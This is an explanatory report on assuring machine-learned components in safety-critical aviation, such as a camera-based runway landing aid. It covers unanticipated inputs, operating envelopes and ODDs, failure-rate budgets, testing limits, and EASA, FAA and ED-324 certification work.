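# Operating envelopes for learned systems facing unanticipated inputs in safety-critical aviation

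## Why unanticipated inputs are a problem for learned components

A learned component is a part of an aircraft or ground system whose behaviour is fitted to data by machine learning instead of being written as rules by engineers. Most candidates in aviation are neural networks, which are long calculations with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers called weights. A training program tunes the weights until the outputs match a set of worked examples. Aircraft makers want these networks for tasks that are hard to write rules for, such as interpreting camera images. An unanticipated input is a type of input that the designers did not foresee when they gathered the data or wrote the conditions of use. A network returns an output for every input, however little the input resembles the examples.

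The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) expects its first proposed rules for artificial intelligence to "maintain the current level of safety". Public comment on the rules closed in March 2026, and the agency had not yet answered the comments in September, according to Ryan (2026) in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. Whether aircraft with learned components can maintain that level depends heavily on what happens when those components receive inputs that nobody anticipated.

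### A camera that finds the runway

*From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions* (Klushyn, Rivero Sesma and colleagues, 2026), which presents work led from Airbus, describes a landing aid that estimates an aircraft's position relative to the runway from a forward-facing camera. The aid is attractive because it does not need the instrument landing system (radio beams that guide aircraft down to equipped runways) or rely directly on satellite navigation.

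The aid works in two steps, which Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, set out. First a neural network takes the image and returns the pixel coordinates yᵢ of known points on the runway, such as its corners. Then an ordinary numerical solver takes the real-world coordinates xᵢ of the same points and searches for the camera position p and orientation R that would put them where the network put them. It minimises the sum

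Σᵢ ‖yᵢ − project(xᵢ; p, R)‖²

where "project" is the geometry of the camera. Only the first step is learned, but the second inherits its mistakes. A runway 45 metres wide, seen from three nautical miles, spans less than half a degree. If the solver had only that width to go on, an error of one per cent in it would move the estimated distance by about 56 metres. Valentin and colleagues add that the calculation becomes sensitive to small errors at low altitude, which is where a landing aid matters most.

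Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, define the landing approach by numerical limits. The aircraft is between 3 and 0.08 nautical miles from the runway, on a descent path of 2.2 to 3.8 degrees and no more than 4 degrees to either side. Roll and yaw stay within 10 degrees, and the nose points between level and 8 degrees down. Their network does the preliminary task of finding the runway in the image, and was trained on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways.

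### From requirement to code

To develop conventional airborne software, engineers start with a requirement on the whole aircraft, divide it into requirements on systems and then on individual items of software and hardware, and then write code. At each step they check that the lower level covers the one above, and they record the links. For example, if a requirement calls for a warning when the aircraft is below 500 feet with its landing gear up, a reviewer can point to the line of code that compares altitude with 500 and to the tests at 499 and 501. Testers also look for unintended behaviour by measuring structural coverage, the share of the code that the tests have run. If no test reached a line, then a test or a requirement is missing, or nobody asked for that code.

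Machine learning breaks this chain near the bottom. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) explains that the designer cannot derive requirements that directly describe the trained network, or show that they cover the level above. The closest thing to a low-level requirement is the network itself, which has thousands of weights, no one of which is responsible for finding the left-hand corner. Test coverage fails too. A strange input tends to send a conventional program down a rarely used branch, but a network runs essentially the same multiplications for a runway and a ploughed field, so nothing in the code marks where tested behaviour ends. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, points out that a single test case can yield 100 per cent coverage because every neuron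 takes some part in processing every input.

With a learned network, the engineer loses the ability to tell, without running it, where it will put the corners in an image that nobody has tried. This problem is not randomness, though people often describe it that way. The remit of the European standards group for AI in aviation, on EUROCAE's *WG-114* page, attributes "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities" to the technology. Bezzecchi and colleagues argue that a network's outputs are neither random nor unpredictable, since they follow the statistics of the training data. Their description is more accurate for a network whose weights no longer change after training, because the same image gives the same corners every time.

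Conventional software can also receive inputs its designers did not anticipate. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) gives the hypothetical example of a take-off function specified for speeds up to Mach 0.4, which heavy cargo aircraft can exceed. Any team could miss such a requirement, but an engineer who discovers the omission in hand-written code can read the code and say what it will do at Mach 0.45. Regulators also cannot solve the problem by demanding a complete specification first. Dario and colleagues observe that designers mostly turn to machine learning because nobody can write such a specification.

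### Inputs unlike the training data

With no specification to read, the examples have to carry the argument. The training distribution is the probability distribution from which one takes the training examples to have come: which images turn up, and how often. Engineers hold some images back and measure the network's error on them. That figure is an average over the training distribution,

E(training) = Σ P(training)(x) · error(x),

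with the sum running over possible images x. In service the same errors carry different weights, P(service)(x), and an image that was vanishingly rare in training may turn up every winter morning. The measured figure is a safe guide to service only so far as the two distributions agree. Any difference between them is a distribution shift.

Researchers commonly distinguish two kinds of unanticipated input. In a covariate shift, the form of the input changes but its meaning stays the same. For example, a landing aid trained on images of runways in clear daylight may receive an image of a runway in haze, with the sun low behind it. In a semantic shift, the content itself is new. An image of a runway with large painted crosses on it may be as sharp and bright as any training image, but the crosses mean that the runway is closed.

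An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is one that the training distribution would rarely or never produce. Networks often perform acceptably on mildly novel inputs and fail on some that look ordinary, so Dario and colleagues use a separate term, out-of-model-scope (OMS), for inputs on which a particular network does not perform acceptably. Whether an input is unanticipated depends on what the designers had in mind. Snow is OOD for a network trained without it, but designers would expect it. A team that knows about the gap can forbid landings on snow or collect images of it, but it can't take either step for a condition nobody has thought of.

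A learned component's predictions are subject to two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the input. At three miles, a runway corner may be only a few blurred pixels, and more training images would not sharpen it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, and relevant data could reduce it. If a network's training data included no snow-covered runways, for example, adding a thousand pictures of them would help. Unanticipated inputs mainly cause epistemic uncertainty. But a network that reports an error margin with each answer has usually learned that margin from the training examples too. Klushyn and colleagues say their own margins are specific to the regime the training data define. Valentin and colleagues warn that a model may be highly confident and severely wrong on OOD inputs.

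### What a flight envelope can and cannot bound

Aviation has long dealt with dangerous conditions by defining the safe ones. At its simplest, an aircraft's flight envelope is a region on a chart of altitude against Mach number within which the aircraft must fly properly. Outside that region, the wing may stall or the structure may be damaged. Instruments measure both quantities continuously and the limits are numbers, so a warning can sound before the aircraft crosses one.

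The idea partly carries over to learned components. Kaakai and colleagues define an envelope for a component used at take-off that covers Mach 0 to 0.4 and altitudes from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet. The landing aid's distances and angles are similar limits, and satellite and inertial sensors can check them in flight. An operating envelope, the set of conditions in which a component has proved good enough to rely on, can start from such a list. Regulators call the stated version an operational design domain.

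Airspeed can be measured and limited directly, but it is harder to set useful limits for an image. A colour picture of one million pixels is a list of three million numbers, each between 0 and 255, and every possible picture satisfies those limits, including pure static. Engineers can compute a picture's brightness or contrast and set bounds on that, but a taxiway and the runway beside it may have the same values. No instrument measures whether an image looks like a runway in the training set, and the closest substitute is the network itself, whose output is in doubt.

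Testing at the edges of an envelope also establishes less for a network than for an aircraft. Aerodynamic forces mostly change smoothly, so test pilots who have flown the limits of an envelope have good reason to trust the aircraft's behavior between them. With networks, by contrast, Dario and colleagues point to errors on inputs well inside the training distribution, including adversarial images, which an attacker has altered too slightly for a person to notice.

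An envelope defined by measured quantities can still omit one that matters. Kaakai and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which their take-off component, at Mach 0.3 and 14,000 feet, responds as though the aircraft were at Mach 0.225. Both altitude and Mach number are within limits, so a monitor that checks them would not detect a problem. The designers had either left out air temperature, which affects the speed of sound and so the Mach number, or assumed that it would match the conditions in which they collected their data. Kaakai and colleagues conclude that monitoring may not detect such cases, because if the designers had known which quantity to monitor, they would have included it in the envelope.

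### Severity classes and assurance levels

How much an unanticipated input matters depends on what a wrong output would do to the aircraft. The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B*, its guidance on analysing the systems of large aeroplanes, sorts failure conditions into five classes by the severity of their effect. The more severe the effect, the lower the permitted probability, a principle that the International Federation of Airworthiness calls proportionality. Each class has a development assurance level (DAL), from A to E, that sets how rigorously engineers must develop the item concerned. The customary figures for large aeroplanes are:

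| Class | Typical effect | Usual ceiling, per flight hour | DAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | No loss of capability, no added crew workload | None | E |
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin, well within the crew's abilities | 1 in 1,000 (10⁻³) | D |
| Major | Significant loss of margin or rise in workload, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 (10⁻⁵) | C |
| Hazardous | Large loss of margin, a crew too stretched to rely on, or a few serious or fatal injuries | 1 in 10 million (10⁻⁷) | B |
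| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion (10⁻⁹) | A |

A learned component's assurance level depends on its use, not its technology. Collins Aerospace chose a cruise-altitude adviser for an early FAA trial of a neural network, and Bezzecchi and colleagues report that it rated only level D because it makes recommendations and the pilot is always in the loop. A landing aid that steers the aircraft in cloud would rank far higher than one that draws a symbol for a pilot who can see the runway. The kind of aircraft also matters. The FAA suggests that level D may be enough for small drones, even where a failure could mean loss of control.

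A DAL specifies how much care developers must take, not a failure rate. A team meets level A by showing that it did the work the level prescribes, not by testing that its software fails less than once in a billion hours. Most of that work is tracing and coverage, which learning from data undermines, so levels A and B are closed to learned components for now. The first issue of the draft industry standard for machine learning is limited to level C and below, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's presentation *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). The standard's target publication date has slipped from June 2026 to 31 December. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA will at first accept no learned items at level A or B.

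### When total risk does not rise

Keeping today's safety does not require a component that never errs. Consider one approach with the landing aid on board, and let u be the chance that it brings an input outside the operating envelope. Harm can come about while the component is in use, with probability a on an approach inside the envelope and b on one outside it. It can also come about after a monitor or the crew has set the component aside. Call the chance of that s, and the chance that the fallback, whatever then does the job, ends in an accident c. Total risk does not rise if

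(1 − u)·a + u·b + s·c ≤ r,

where r is the risk of the same approach flown by today's means.

The right-hand side varies. At a runway with no radio guidance, r is the risk of a pilot judging the approach by eye, and a mediocre aid might improve on it. Certification is stricter than the inequality, because each failure condition must meet its own ceiling, and a benefit elsewhere does not offset a breach. Lowering one term on the left can also raise another. A monitor that rejects every slightly odd image will lower b but raise s, and the crew then flies more approaches on the fallback.

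Engineers can estimate a from test images and flights, and s and c from trials. They have much less evidence for u and b, because both concern inputs that nobody has listed. If the failure is catastrophic and nothing downstream catches it, u would have to be on the order of one in a billion, and 6,410 images of 22 runways provide almost no information about an event that rare.

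## Setting the failure rate that must be met

### A budget for one approach

A ceiling on total risk is more useful to engineers once they divide it among quantities they can estimate separately. Suppose that a share q of the landing aid's approaches falls outside its operating envelope. Inside the envelope, the aid gives a dangerously wrong position on a fraction p_in of approaches. Outside it, the fraction is p_out, which is likely to be far higher. A runtime monitor, a separate function that flags outputs the aircraft should not trust, catches some of the dangerous outputs outside the envelope and misses a fraction m of them. The rate of dangerous outputs that get through, per approach, is then

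risk = (1 − q)·p_in + q·m·p_out.

This has the same form as the earlier test for total risk, with q in place of u. But it counts wrong outputs rather than accidents, and it leaves out the risk of flying on the fallback. It also includes errors that the monitor catches inside the envelope, so it may overstate the risk slightly.

The following numbers are illustrative. The target is one dangerous output in 100,000 approaches. One approach in 1,000 falls outside the envelope, p_in is 5 in a million, and p_out is 0.2. Then

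0.999 × 0.000005 + 0.001 × m × 0.2 ≤ 0.00001,

which gives m ≤ 0.025. The monitor may miss at most about 2.5 per cent of the dangerous outputs, or one in 40. Without a monitor, m is 1 and the rate is about one in 4,900 approaches, some twenty times the target. The target resembles the customary ceiling for a major failure, though that ceiling is per flight hour. If each flight lasts two hours and ends in one approach, one in 100,000 approaches is one in 200,000 flight hours.

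The permitted miss rate is very sensitive to the other numbers:

| Change to the example | Highest permitted m |
|---|---|
| None | 2.5% |
| q is 1 in 10,000 | 25% |
| q is 1 in 100 | 0.25% |
| p_out is 1 (the aid always fails outside the envelope) | 0.5% |
| p_in is 9 in a million | 0.5% |
| p_in is 11 in a million | None: errors inside the envelope exceed the target |
| Target is 1 in 10 million | None, unless p_in falls at least fiftyfold |

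A developer who underestimates q by a factor of ten therefore needs a monitor ten times better than planned.

The miss rate m is also narrower than the figure people usually quote for a detector. It is the share of *dangerous* outputs outside the envelope that the monitor misses. A monitor can catch 99 per cent of unusual images while missing most of the dangerous ones. Suppose that, of 1,000 images from outside the envelope, 200 lead to dangerous outputs. A monitor that misses 10 of the 1,000 catches 99 per cent, but if all 10 are among the 200, m is 5 per cent and the aid fails its target.

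Developers can also move the boundary of the envelope. Suppose haze affects one approach in 100 and causes three-fifths of the dangerous outputs inside the envelope. If the developer moves haze outside the envelope, p_in falls to about 2 in a million, and the monitor may catch the errors that haze causes. The permitted m rises to about 4 per cent, provided the monitor works as well in haze as elsewhere. But crews must then fly an extra one per cent of approaches by other means, and the formula leaves out the risk of doing so.

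### How much testing can establish

If the true rate of dangerous outputs is p, the chance that n independent trials all turn out clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians ask how large p could be before a clean run became surprising. If they count a chance below one in twenty as surprising, they solve

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

If a system completes n trials without a dangerous output, we can be 95 per cent confident that its rate of dangerous outputs is below about 3/n. A landing aid with a target of one dangerous output in 100,000 approaches therefore needs 300,000 test approaches without one. If one dangerous output occurs during the tests, the requirement rises to about 474,000 approaches.

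The strictest ceiling, a rate below one failure per billion flight hours, is too low to verify by testing. By the same rule, testers would need three billion hours without a failure, which would take a thousand aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, a thousand years.

Testing the terms separately is harder than testing their sum. Supporting a claim that p_in is below 5 in a million takes 600,000 clean approaches inside the envelope. To support a claim that m is below 2.5 per cent, the monitor must catch every one of about 120 dangerous outputs outside the envelope. In ordinary flying, such outputs occur on one approach in 5,000, so collecting 120 would also take about 600,000 approaches. If engineers sought out snow, low sun and closed runways, they would need only about 600 approaches, since one in five in such conditions gives a dangerous output.

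But that shortcut leaves out unanticipated conditions, which matter most here. The 3/n rule applies only to the mix of conditions sampled in the trials, and engineers can only stage conditions they have thought of. A monitor that catches 120 out of 120 failures in snow and low sun may still miss every failure of a type that nobody staged. Flying ordinary routes samples unanticipated conditions, but only as often as they naturally occur. For example, if 3,000 representative approaches include no unlisted condition, engineers can conclude that such conditions affect fewer than about one approach in 1,000, but they learn nothing about how the aid or its monitor behaves in them.

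Video frames from the same approach cannot be counted as separate trials, because the 3/n rule holds only if trials are independent. Consecutive frames show the same runway under the same sun, through the same dirt on the lens. If the network misplaces a corner in one frame, it will probably misplace it in the next, and if it gets the first one right, the second adds little evidence. At 130 knots, the flight from 3 nautical miles to 0.08 takes about 81 seconds, and a camera running at 30 frames a second takes about 2,400 pictures in that time. About 124 approaches would therefore supply 300,000 frames, but 124 approaches without a failure would show only that the failure rate per approach is below about 2.4 per cent.

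Survey statisticians use a correction for clustered samples that gives a sense of the loss. If k frames from one approach have an average correlation ρ in their errors, they are worth roughly

k / (1 + (k − 1)·ρ)

independent frames. With 2,400 frames and a correlation of 0.1, an approach is worth about ten frames. With a correlation of 0.5 it is worth two, and a faster camera would barely change that.

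Whole approaches can also be statistically dependent on each other. Three hundred thousand landings on 22 runways provide a lot of evidence about those runways, but the network may still fail every time on a twenty-third with an unusual marking. The sample size for estimating the share of runways that cause trouble is 22, and even a perfect record is consistent with trouble on up to about 13 per cent of runways. Retraining adds to the difficulty because the record was collected with the old weights. The FAA requires safety assurance for each new version of a trained model.

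According to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), researchers have pursued formal verification because no finite test set can certify a large input space. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a network's outputs obey a stated rule for every input in some region. An early tool called Reluplex proved ten such properties for prototype networks in ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. Those networks take a few numbers, such as the distance and heading of another aircraft, and engineers can write a rule about them, such as not ordering a sharp turn when the other aircraft is far away. A landing aid takes millions of pixel values, and nobody has a formula for the set of images that show a runway. Proof can help with small changes to a known image, but for now the landing aid's failure-rate budget rests mostly on statistics and on control of the development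 process.

### EASA's proposals

Authorities have not relaxed the failure-rate limits for learned components. In a paper for a September conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) states that AI "cannot lower safety expectations". Regulators are working on what evidence a developer must provide and for which functions they will consider it.

EASA published its first proposed rules for AI in aviation, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. EASA presents them as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, written in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The proposal covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics. It applies to supervised learning, in which the training examples come with correct answers, and to unsupervised learning, in which they don't, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory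 proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply this general framework to individual fields such as aircraft design and air traffic management. In September, Ryan described the second proposal as still to come.

The law behind the NPA has also changed since EASA drafted it. In June 2026 the European Parliament (2026) voted to amend both the AI Act and the EU's basic aviation regulation, and the resulting text appeared in July as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026).

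EASA sorts applications by the relationship between the system and the person using it. The lowest level, 0, is for systems that gather or analyse information without any link to a decision. The other three could each include a version of the landing aid, as the last column illustrates:

| Level | EASA's description | A possible landing aid |
|---|---|---|
| 1: augmentation and assistance | Supports a person's gathering of information, analysis or decisions | Outlines the runway on the pilot's display |
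| 2: cooperation or collaboration | Decides or acts automatically under human oversight | Guides the autopilot while the pilot supervises |
| 3: advanced automation | Operates with limited or no human intervention in real time | Lands a cargo drone with a remote supervisor, or with none |

EASA needs the severity classes as well as these levels, because the levels do not measure danger. A Level 1 aid could lead a pilot in cloud to fly towards the wrong side of the runway, while a Level 3 system that sorts maintenance photographs might harm nobody. The level does affect how much a person might contribute to meeting the target. At Levels 1 and 2, a developer may argue that the pilot will catch some of the dangerous outputs that the monitor misses. With no human present, the developer cannot make that argument, and the component, its monitor and the fallback have to meet the whole target. EASA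 also warns in its conference paper that simply putting a human "in the loop" is not enough.

The NPA covers only Levels 1 and 2. EASA (2026) addressed Level 3 in June, when it released Proposed Issue 03 of its AI concept paper, a guidance document for companies preparing early applications. The new issue covers operations in which the human user is remote or absent. It also adds symbolic AI, which works from explicit rules and facts, and reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward. Comments closed on 12 August. EASA's September conference paper still listed the issue as proposed, and the latest completed version in that list was Issue 2, from March 2024.

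Reinforcement learning would complicate the risk formula. The landing aid's network only interprets images, but a network trained to steer by trial and reward would influence which situations it meets next. A small steering error could take the aircraft to an angle that never occurred in training. Because q would then depend partly on the network itself, engineers could not estimate it from records of how pilots fly the same approach.

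### The FAA's roadmap

In the United States, the FAA has put more weight on individual projects than on general rules. Version I of its roadmap, signed in July 2024, sets out principles and planned work rather than detailed certification requirements. The FAA expects its existing regulations on aircraft equipment to be adequate for trained models. These regulations require a system to do its job without creating an unacceptable hazard. For each project, the FAA and the applicant agree on acceptable evidence in a document called an issue paper. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that Collins Aerospace and the FAA completed one for the cruise-altitude adviser, and that it applies to several of the FAA's equipment standards.

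The FAA distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed in service, from "learning" AI, which continues to change. It has given learning AI lower priority and expects it to remain a research subject for more than three years. Testing considerations support that order, because a fixed network can accumulate 300,000 approaches without a failure, while a network whose weights change after every flight is slightly different each time it is tested.

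For fixed networks, the FAA wants companies to begin with less critical functions and move to more critical ones as experience grows. It estimated in 2024 that internationally agreed methods for highly critical functions might be possible in three to five years. It scheduled draft policy documents for late 2024 and position papers on particular uses for early 2026. It gave no date for advisory circulars, the documents in which it normally tells all applicants how they can comply.

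The FAA roadmap also notes that the anomalous behaviour of a learned component may not be "identified, or even identifiable". This leaves a gap in the usual safety analysis, in which engineers list the ways a part can fail and trace the effect of each. For a valve, they can list "stuck open" and "stuck shut" and estimate how often each happens, but they have no comparable list of the images on which a network will misplace a runway corner. A value such as 0.2 for p_out therefore has to come from trials in conditions that somebody chose.

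### The draft industry standard

European and American regulators both hope to rely on a shared standard, which EUROCAE calls ED-324 and SAE International calls ARP6983. A joint committee formed in 2019 has been writing it, and progress has been slow. The first SAE ballot, which ended in April 2025, drew about 1,800 comments, and EUROCAE consulted the public that August and September (*Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025). The committee's target date moved from June 2026 to the third quarter, the date in EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025*, and then to 31 December. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) records that the standard was still a draft on 2 October. EUROCAE's working-group page lists the next committee meeting for 7 December.

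The first issue of the standard applies to models that engineers train on labelled examples and then freeze. It covers assurance levels no stricter than C and the corresponding levels for air traffic management. According to the SAE International and EUROCAE presentation, developers must still analyse the hazards of the whole function, and cannot use the standard if they find that a stricter level is needed. The committee describes this limit as protection against the uncertainties of a new technology. The first issue does not cover human factors or information security. A planned second issue would add techniques such as reinforcement learning, and an analysis of what that would require is due in June 2027.

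Within those limits, the committee treats a deployed model as ordinary software, which is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. It also equates safety in machine learning with performance at agreed thresholds. These two ideas are compatible only if "correct" allows for some errors. The landing aid, which gives dangerous outputs on 5 in a million approaches inside its envelope, would count as correct if its requirement allowed that many. Whether a model qualifies therefore depends on the threshold, which has to come from a failure-rate budget for the whole aircraft.

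Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA worries mainly about whether the standard will be ready in time for its rulemaking. The FAA objects that the draft focuses more on the development process than on the finished model. It wants applicants to set requirements for the model's properties, including its expected error, the statistical confidence in its output, and its sensitivity to small changes in the input. The FAA also defines unintended behaviour as what the model does outside its operational design domain.

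The FAA's list is closer to the terms of the risk formula, and a developer who supplied those figures could partly estimate p_in and p_out. With a target of one in 100,000, a determined company could fly or record enough approaches to support its estimate directly. It could not do so for a target of one in a billion, and would have to rely on the development process, as makers of conventional software do.

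### Is the limit at level C too strict?

Supporters of the limit can point out that at levels A and B, a network's developer would have neither enough test hours nor an accepted replacement for them. Developers of conventional level A software do not test it for three billion hours either, so the shortage of test hours alone does not justify treating networks differently. But they can rely on tracing and test coverage instead, and neither works for a network's weights. EASA's own reasons, as Bezzecchi and colleagues describe them, are similar: operational experience is limited and the industry lacks accepted assurance techniques.

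Shared errors strengthen this case. Worn parts tend to fail at different times on different aircraft, but every aircraft with the same landing aid has the same network. If low sun behind haze at one airport shifts the network's estimate of the runway corners, it may mislead every aircraft using the aid to land there that morning. A second copy of the network on board would make the same mistake.

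Excluding a function also carries a safety risk, for example at runways where pilots now have to land by eye. EASA accepts that some AI applications bring safety improvements that conventional methods could not. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for two helicopter makers and an avionics company, want functions that find casualties in difficult conditions, detect unforeseen obstacles and replan the flight path around them, reduce the crew's workload, and predict mechanical failures.

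Their list does not show that the limit is the main obstacle. Finding casualties and predicting failures could often fit at level C or D, because a person can check the result before acting. Their complaint is mostly about delay and the cost of satisfying two authorities separately. The limit matters more for a system that steers around an obstacle by itself or a landing aid that guides an airliner in cloud. The early candidates for approval are less demanding. Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, names runway overrun alerts, followed by traffic detection. However, EASA slides published by ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, include visual landing among the concrete uses.

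The limit is also less restrictive for small aircraft. EUROCAE explains that a catastrophic failure requires level A on a large passenger aeroplane, but may require only level C on many light ones. If a landing aid's failure could destroy the aircraft, the draft standard might therefore cover it on a four-seat aeroplane but not on an airliner. Regulators already accept this lower level of assurance for light aircraft, and applying the standard there would let developers gain experience where fewer people are on board.

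Surrounding the network with conventional equipment may not bring it within the limit, even if it makes dangerous failures rarer. In the illustrative budget, a monitor that misses one dangerous output in 40 makes the aid's failures outside the envelope 40 times rarer. In conventional design, engineers can sometimes give one item a less strict assurance level if an independent item can contain its failures. But according to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA allows no reduction "simply because" a learned component is a subset of a larger system. That wording leaves some doubt about whether an independent monitor, itself developed to level A, could justify a reduction for the network. If it could not, the network would remain outside the limit however good the monitor was.

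The present limit seems prudent for airliners, but experience at level C will not produce the evidence needed at level A. Suppose that 500 aircraft carry the landing aid and each makes four landings a day. If the network is not retrained and produces no dangerous outputs, the fleet's record would support a failure rate of one in 100,000 approaches after 150 days, one in 10 million after about 41 years, and one in a billion after about 4,100 years. Regulators could therefore use service records to justify moderate targets fairly soon, but they would have to accept some other type of evidence to open level A.

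## Writing down the operating envelope

The failure-rate budget counts approaches inside the operating envelope separately from those outside it, so its figures mean little until somebody writes down where the boundary is. If two engineers disagree about whether an approach in light rain is inside the envelope, they will get different values of q, p_in and p_out from the same flights.

### From concept of operations to ODD

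Engineers begin with a concept of operations, which describes who will use the system, for what, and how people and the system share the work. For the landing aid, it might describe an airline pilot who switches the aid on three miles out, supervises while it guides the autopilot, and goes around if it drops out. The engineers use this description to derive the operational domain (OD), the conditions in which the whole system must work. They then divide the system into functions, decide which of them a learned component will perform, and write an operational design domain (ODD) for that component.

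Issue 2 of EASA's concept paper defines the ODD as the conditions of operation "under which a given AI/ML constituent is specifically designed to function as intended". These conditions can include limits on environment, geography and time of day. A constituent is one or more trained models together with the ordinary software that prepares their inputs and processes their outputs. EASA asks for an ODD as well as an OD because the OD describes the whole system and rarely has enough detail to guide the choice of training data. Developers also use the ODD to monitor data in operation. The car industry, where the term began, applies "ODD" to the whole driving system, so engineers from the two industries can easily misunderstand each other.

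EASA sets objectives for these documents but does not prescribe a method. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026) propose one in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* and apply it to PYCASX, an experimental collision-avoidance system. Existing designs look up their advice in very large precomputed tables, which PYCASX compresses with neural networks. Its VCAS component advises pilots to climb or descend, and its HCAS component advises them to turn.

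The OD for PYCASX is a table in which each row gives an attribute, its values, and whether the designers include or exclude them. It includes altitudes from 10,000 to 66,000 feet, airspeeds up to 600 knots and vertical rates up to 5,000 feet per minute, and it excludes adverse weather. Werner and colleagues then converted these limits into the quantities that each component uses. VCAS, for example, needs the difference in altitude between two aircraft rather than the altitude of either. Two aircraft moving vertically towards each other at 5,000 feet per minute each close 10,000 feet in 60 seconds, which is the limit in the VCAS table. The HCAS limit of 122,000 feet is about the distance that two aircraft close in a minute when flying head-on at 600 knots each.

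Werner and colleagues judge that they fully met eight of the eleven requirements they took from EASA's paper and partly met the other three. They count 16 attributes in their ODD for HCAS, compared with six in an earlier one by the research consortium MLEAP. Some of the additions clearly matter. For example, without an attribute for aircraft type, helicopter encounters could enter the training data unnoticed.

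A longer table can still be wrong, however. Following earlier research, Werner and colleagues set the pilot's reaction time to exactly zero and assumed no GPS error. Taken literally, that envelope excludes every flight with a human pilot. They also left blank the statistical distributions that EASA requires for every attribute that varies, because these depend on data they had yet to collect.

### Where a data point can fall

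Kaakai and colleagues sort data by where it falls relative to the boundary. In their take-off example, the constituent and the model have the same upper limits of Mach 0.4 and 15,000 feet. The designers have too little data from airports below sea level, so they restrict the model to altitudes of zero and above. The model's envelope is therefore smaller than the constituent's and lies inside it, and other software must handle airports below sea level.

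| Category | Meaning | Example, relative to the model's envelope |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Inside the envelope, away from its limits | Mach 0.225 at 14,000 feet |
| Edge case | Exactly one quantity at its limit | Mach 0.1 at sea level |
| Feasible corner case | Several quantities at their limits, in a combination the model must handle | Mach 0.4 at sea level |
| Infeasible corner case | Several quantities at their limits, in a combination outside the intended use | Mach 0 at 15,000 feet, where there are no runways |
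| Outlier | Outside the envelope | Mach 0.4 at 1,300 feet below sea level |
| Inlier | A point that lands inside through a data-handling error | Mach 0.35 at 20,000 feet, wrongly scaled to 2,000 feet |
| Novelty | Within every listed limit, but only because the designers left out a quantity | Mach 0.3 at 14,000 feet in unusually warm air |

The name "inlier" is confusing because in machine learning it often means an ordinary, trustworthy point. A point's category also depends on which envelope it is judged against. Mach 0.1 at sea level is an edge case for the model but nominal for the constituent, whose minimum altitude is 1,300 feet lower.

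Software can find edge cases, corner cases and outliers by comparing numbers with limits. It needs an independent source, such as a second altitude measurement, to catch an inlier. A novelty passes every comparison, and Kaakai and colleagues suggest that it may be detectable only if the output is out of range. They therefore rely mainly on a thorough search for relevant quantities during design. Many unanticipated inputs will be novelties, since a condition nobody foresaw will exceed a written limit only by chance.

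### The landing aid's envelope

The illustrative landing aid uses ranges from *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* (Cappi, Cohen and colleagues, 2024), which were written for LARD, a public collection of runway images. *LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026) revised the ranges for a larger collection.

| Quantity | 2024 range | 2026 range |
|---|---|---|
| Distance along the approach | 0.08 to 3 nautical miles from the aiming point | 280 to 6,000 metres from the threshold |
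| Vertical path angle | 2.2 to 3.8 degrees | 1.8 to 5.2 degrees |
| Lateral path angle | Up to 4 degrees either side | Up to 3 degrees either side |
| Pitch (nose up or down) | 8 degrees down to level | 15 degrees down to 5 degrees up |
| Roll (bank) | Up to 10 degrees | Up to 30 degrees beyond 4,500 metres, 15 from there to 2,500 metres, 10 closer in |
| Yaw (nose left or right of the runway's direction) | Up to 10 degrees | Up to 24 degrees beyond 2,500 metres, 18.5 closer in |

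Cappi and colleagues added written conditions as the work went on. The runway must have the row of painted stripes that marks its beginning. The aircraft must be within the approach limits of only one runway, because their detector cannot tell which of two parallel runways the pilot intends to use. The whole runway must be visible. They also required clear daylight and good weather, because Google Earth Studio, which supplied their images, could not produce bad weather or realistic night scenes.

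The weather condition comes from a limit of the drawing program, not from a requirement of flight. A research team can reasonably work within that limit, but an airline would end up with a landing aid that it could not use in rain. Cappi and colleagues say that such restrictions must be negotiated with the designers of the whole system. They later added a flight simulator that can draw weather, and considered the restriction obsolete.

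Engineers also have to check that the conditions are consistent with each other. The aiming point is a pair of painted blocks 300 metres past the threshold, the line where the landing runway begins. An aircraft 0.08 nautical miles (148 metres) short of the aiming point has therefore already crossed the threshold. The runway's near corners are behind the camera, so the whole runway cannot be visible. The 2026 ranges avoid this conflict by stopping 280 metres before the threshold.

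Parallel runways cause another conflict. Suppose two runways are 230 metres apart, with their thresholds level. Three miles out, an aircraft lined up with one is only 2.4 degrees off the centreline of the other, so it is within the 4-degree limit for both. The approach comes inside the envelope only when the aircraft leaves the second runway's limits, about 1.8 miles out. This is a serious restriction, because airports with two or more runways handle 80 per cent of commercial traffic, according to Bougacha and colleagues. Their revised envelope allows for several runways in one image.

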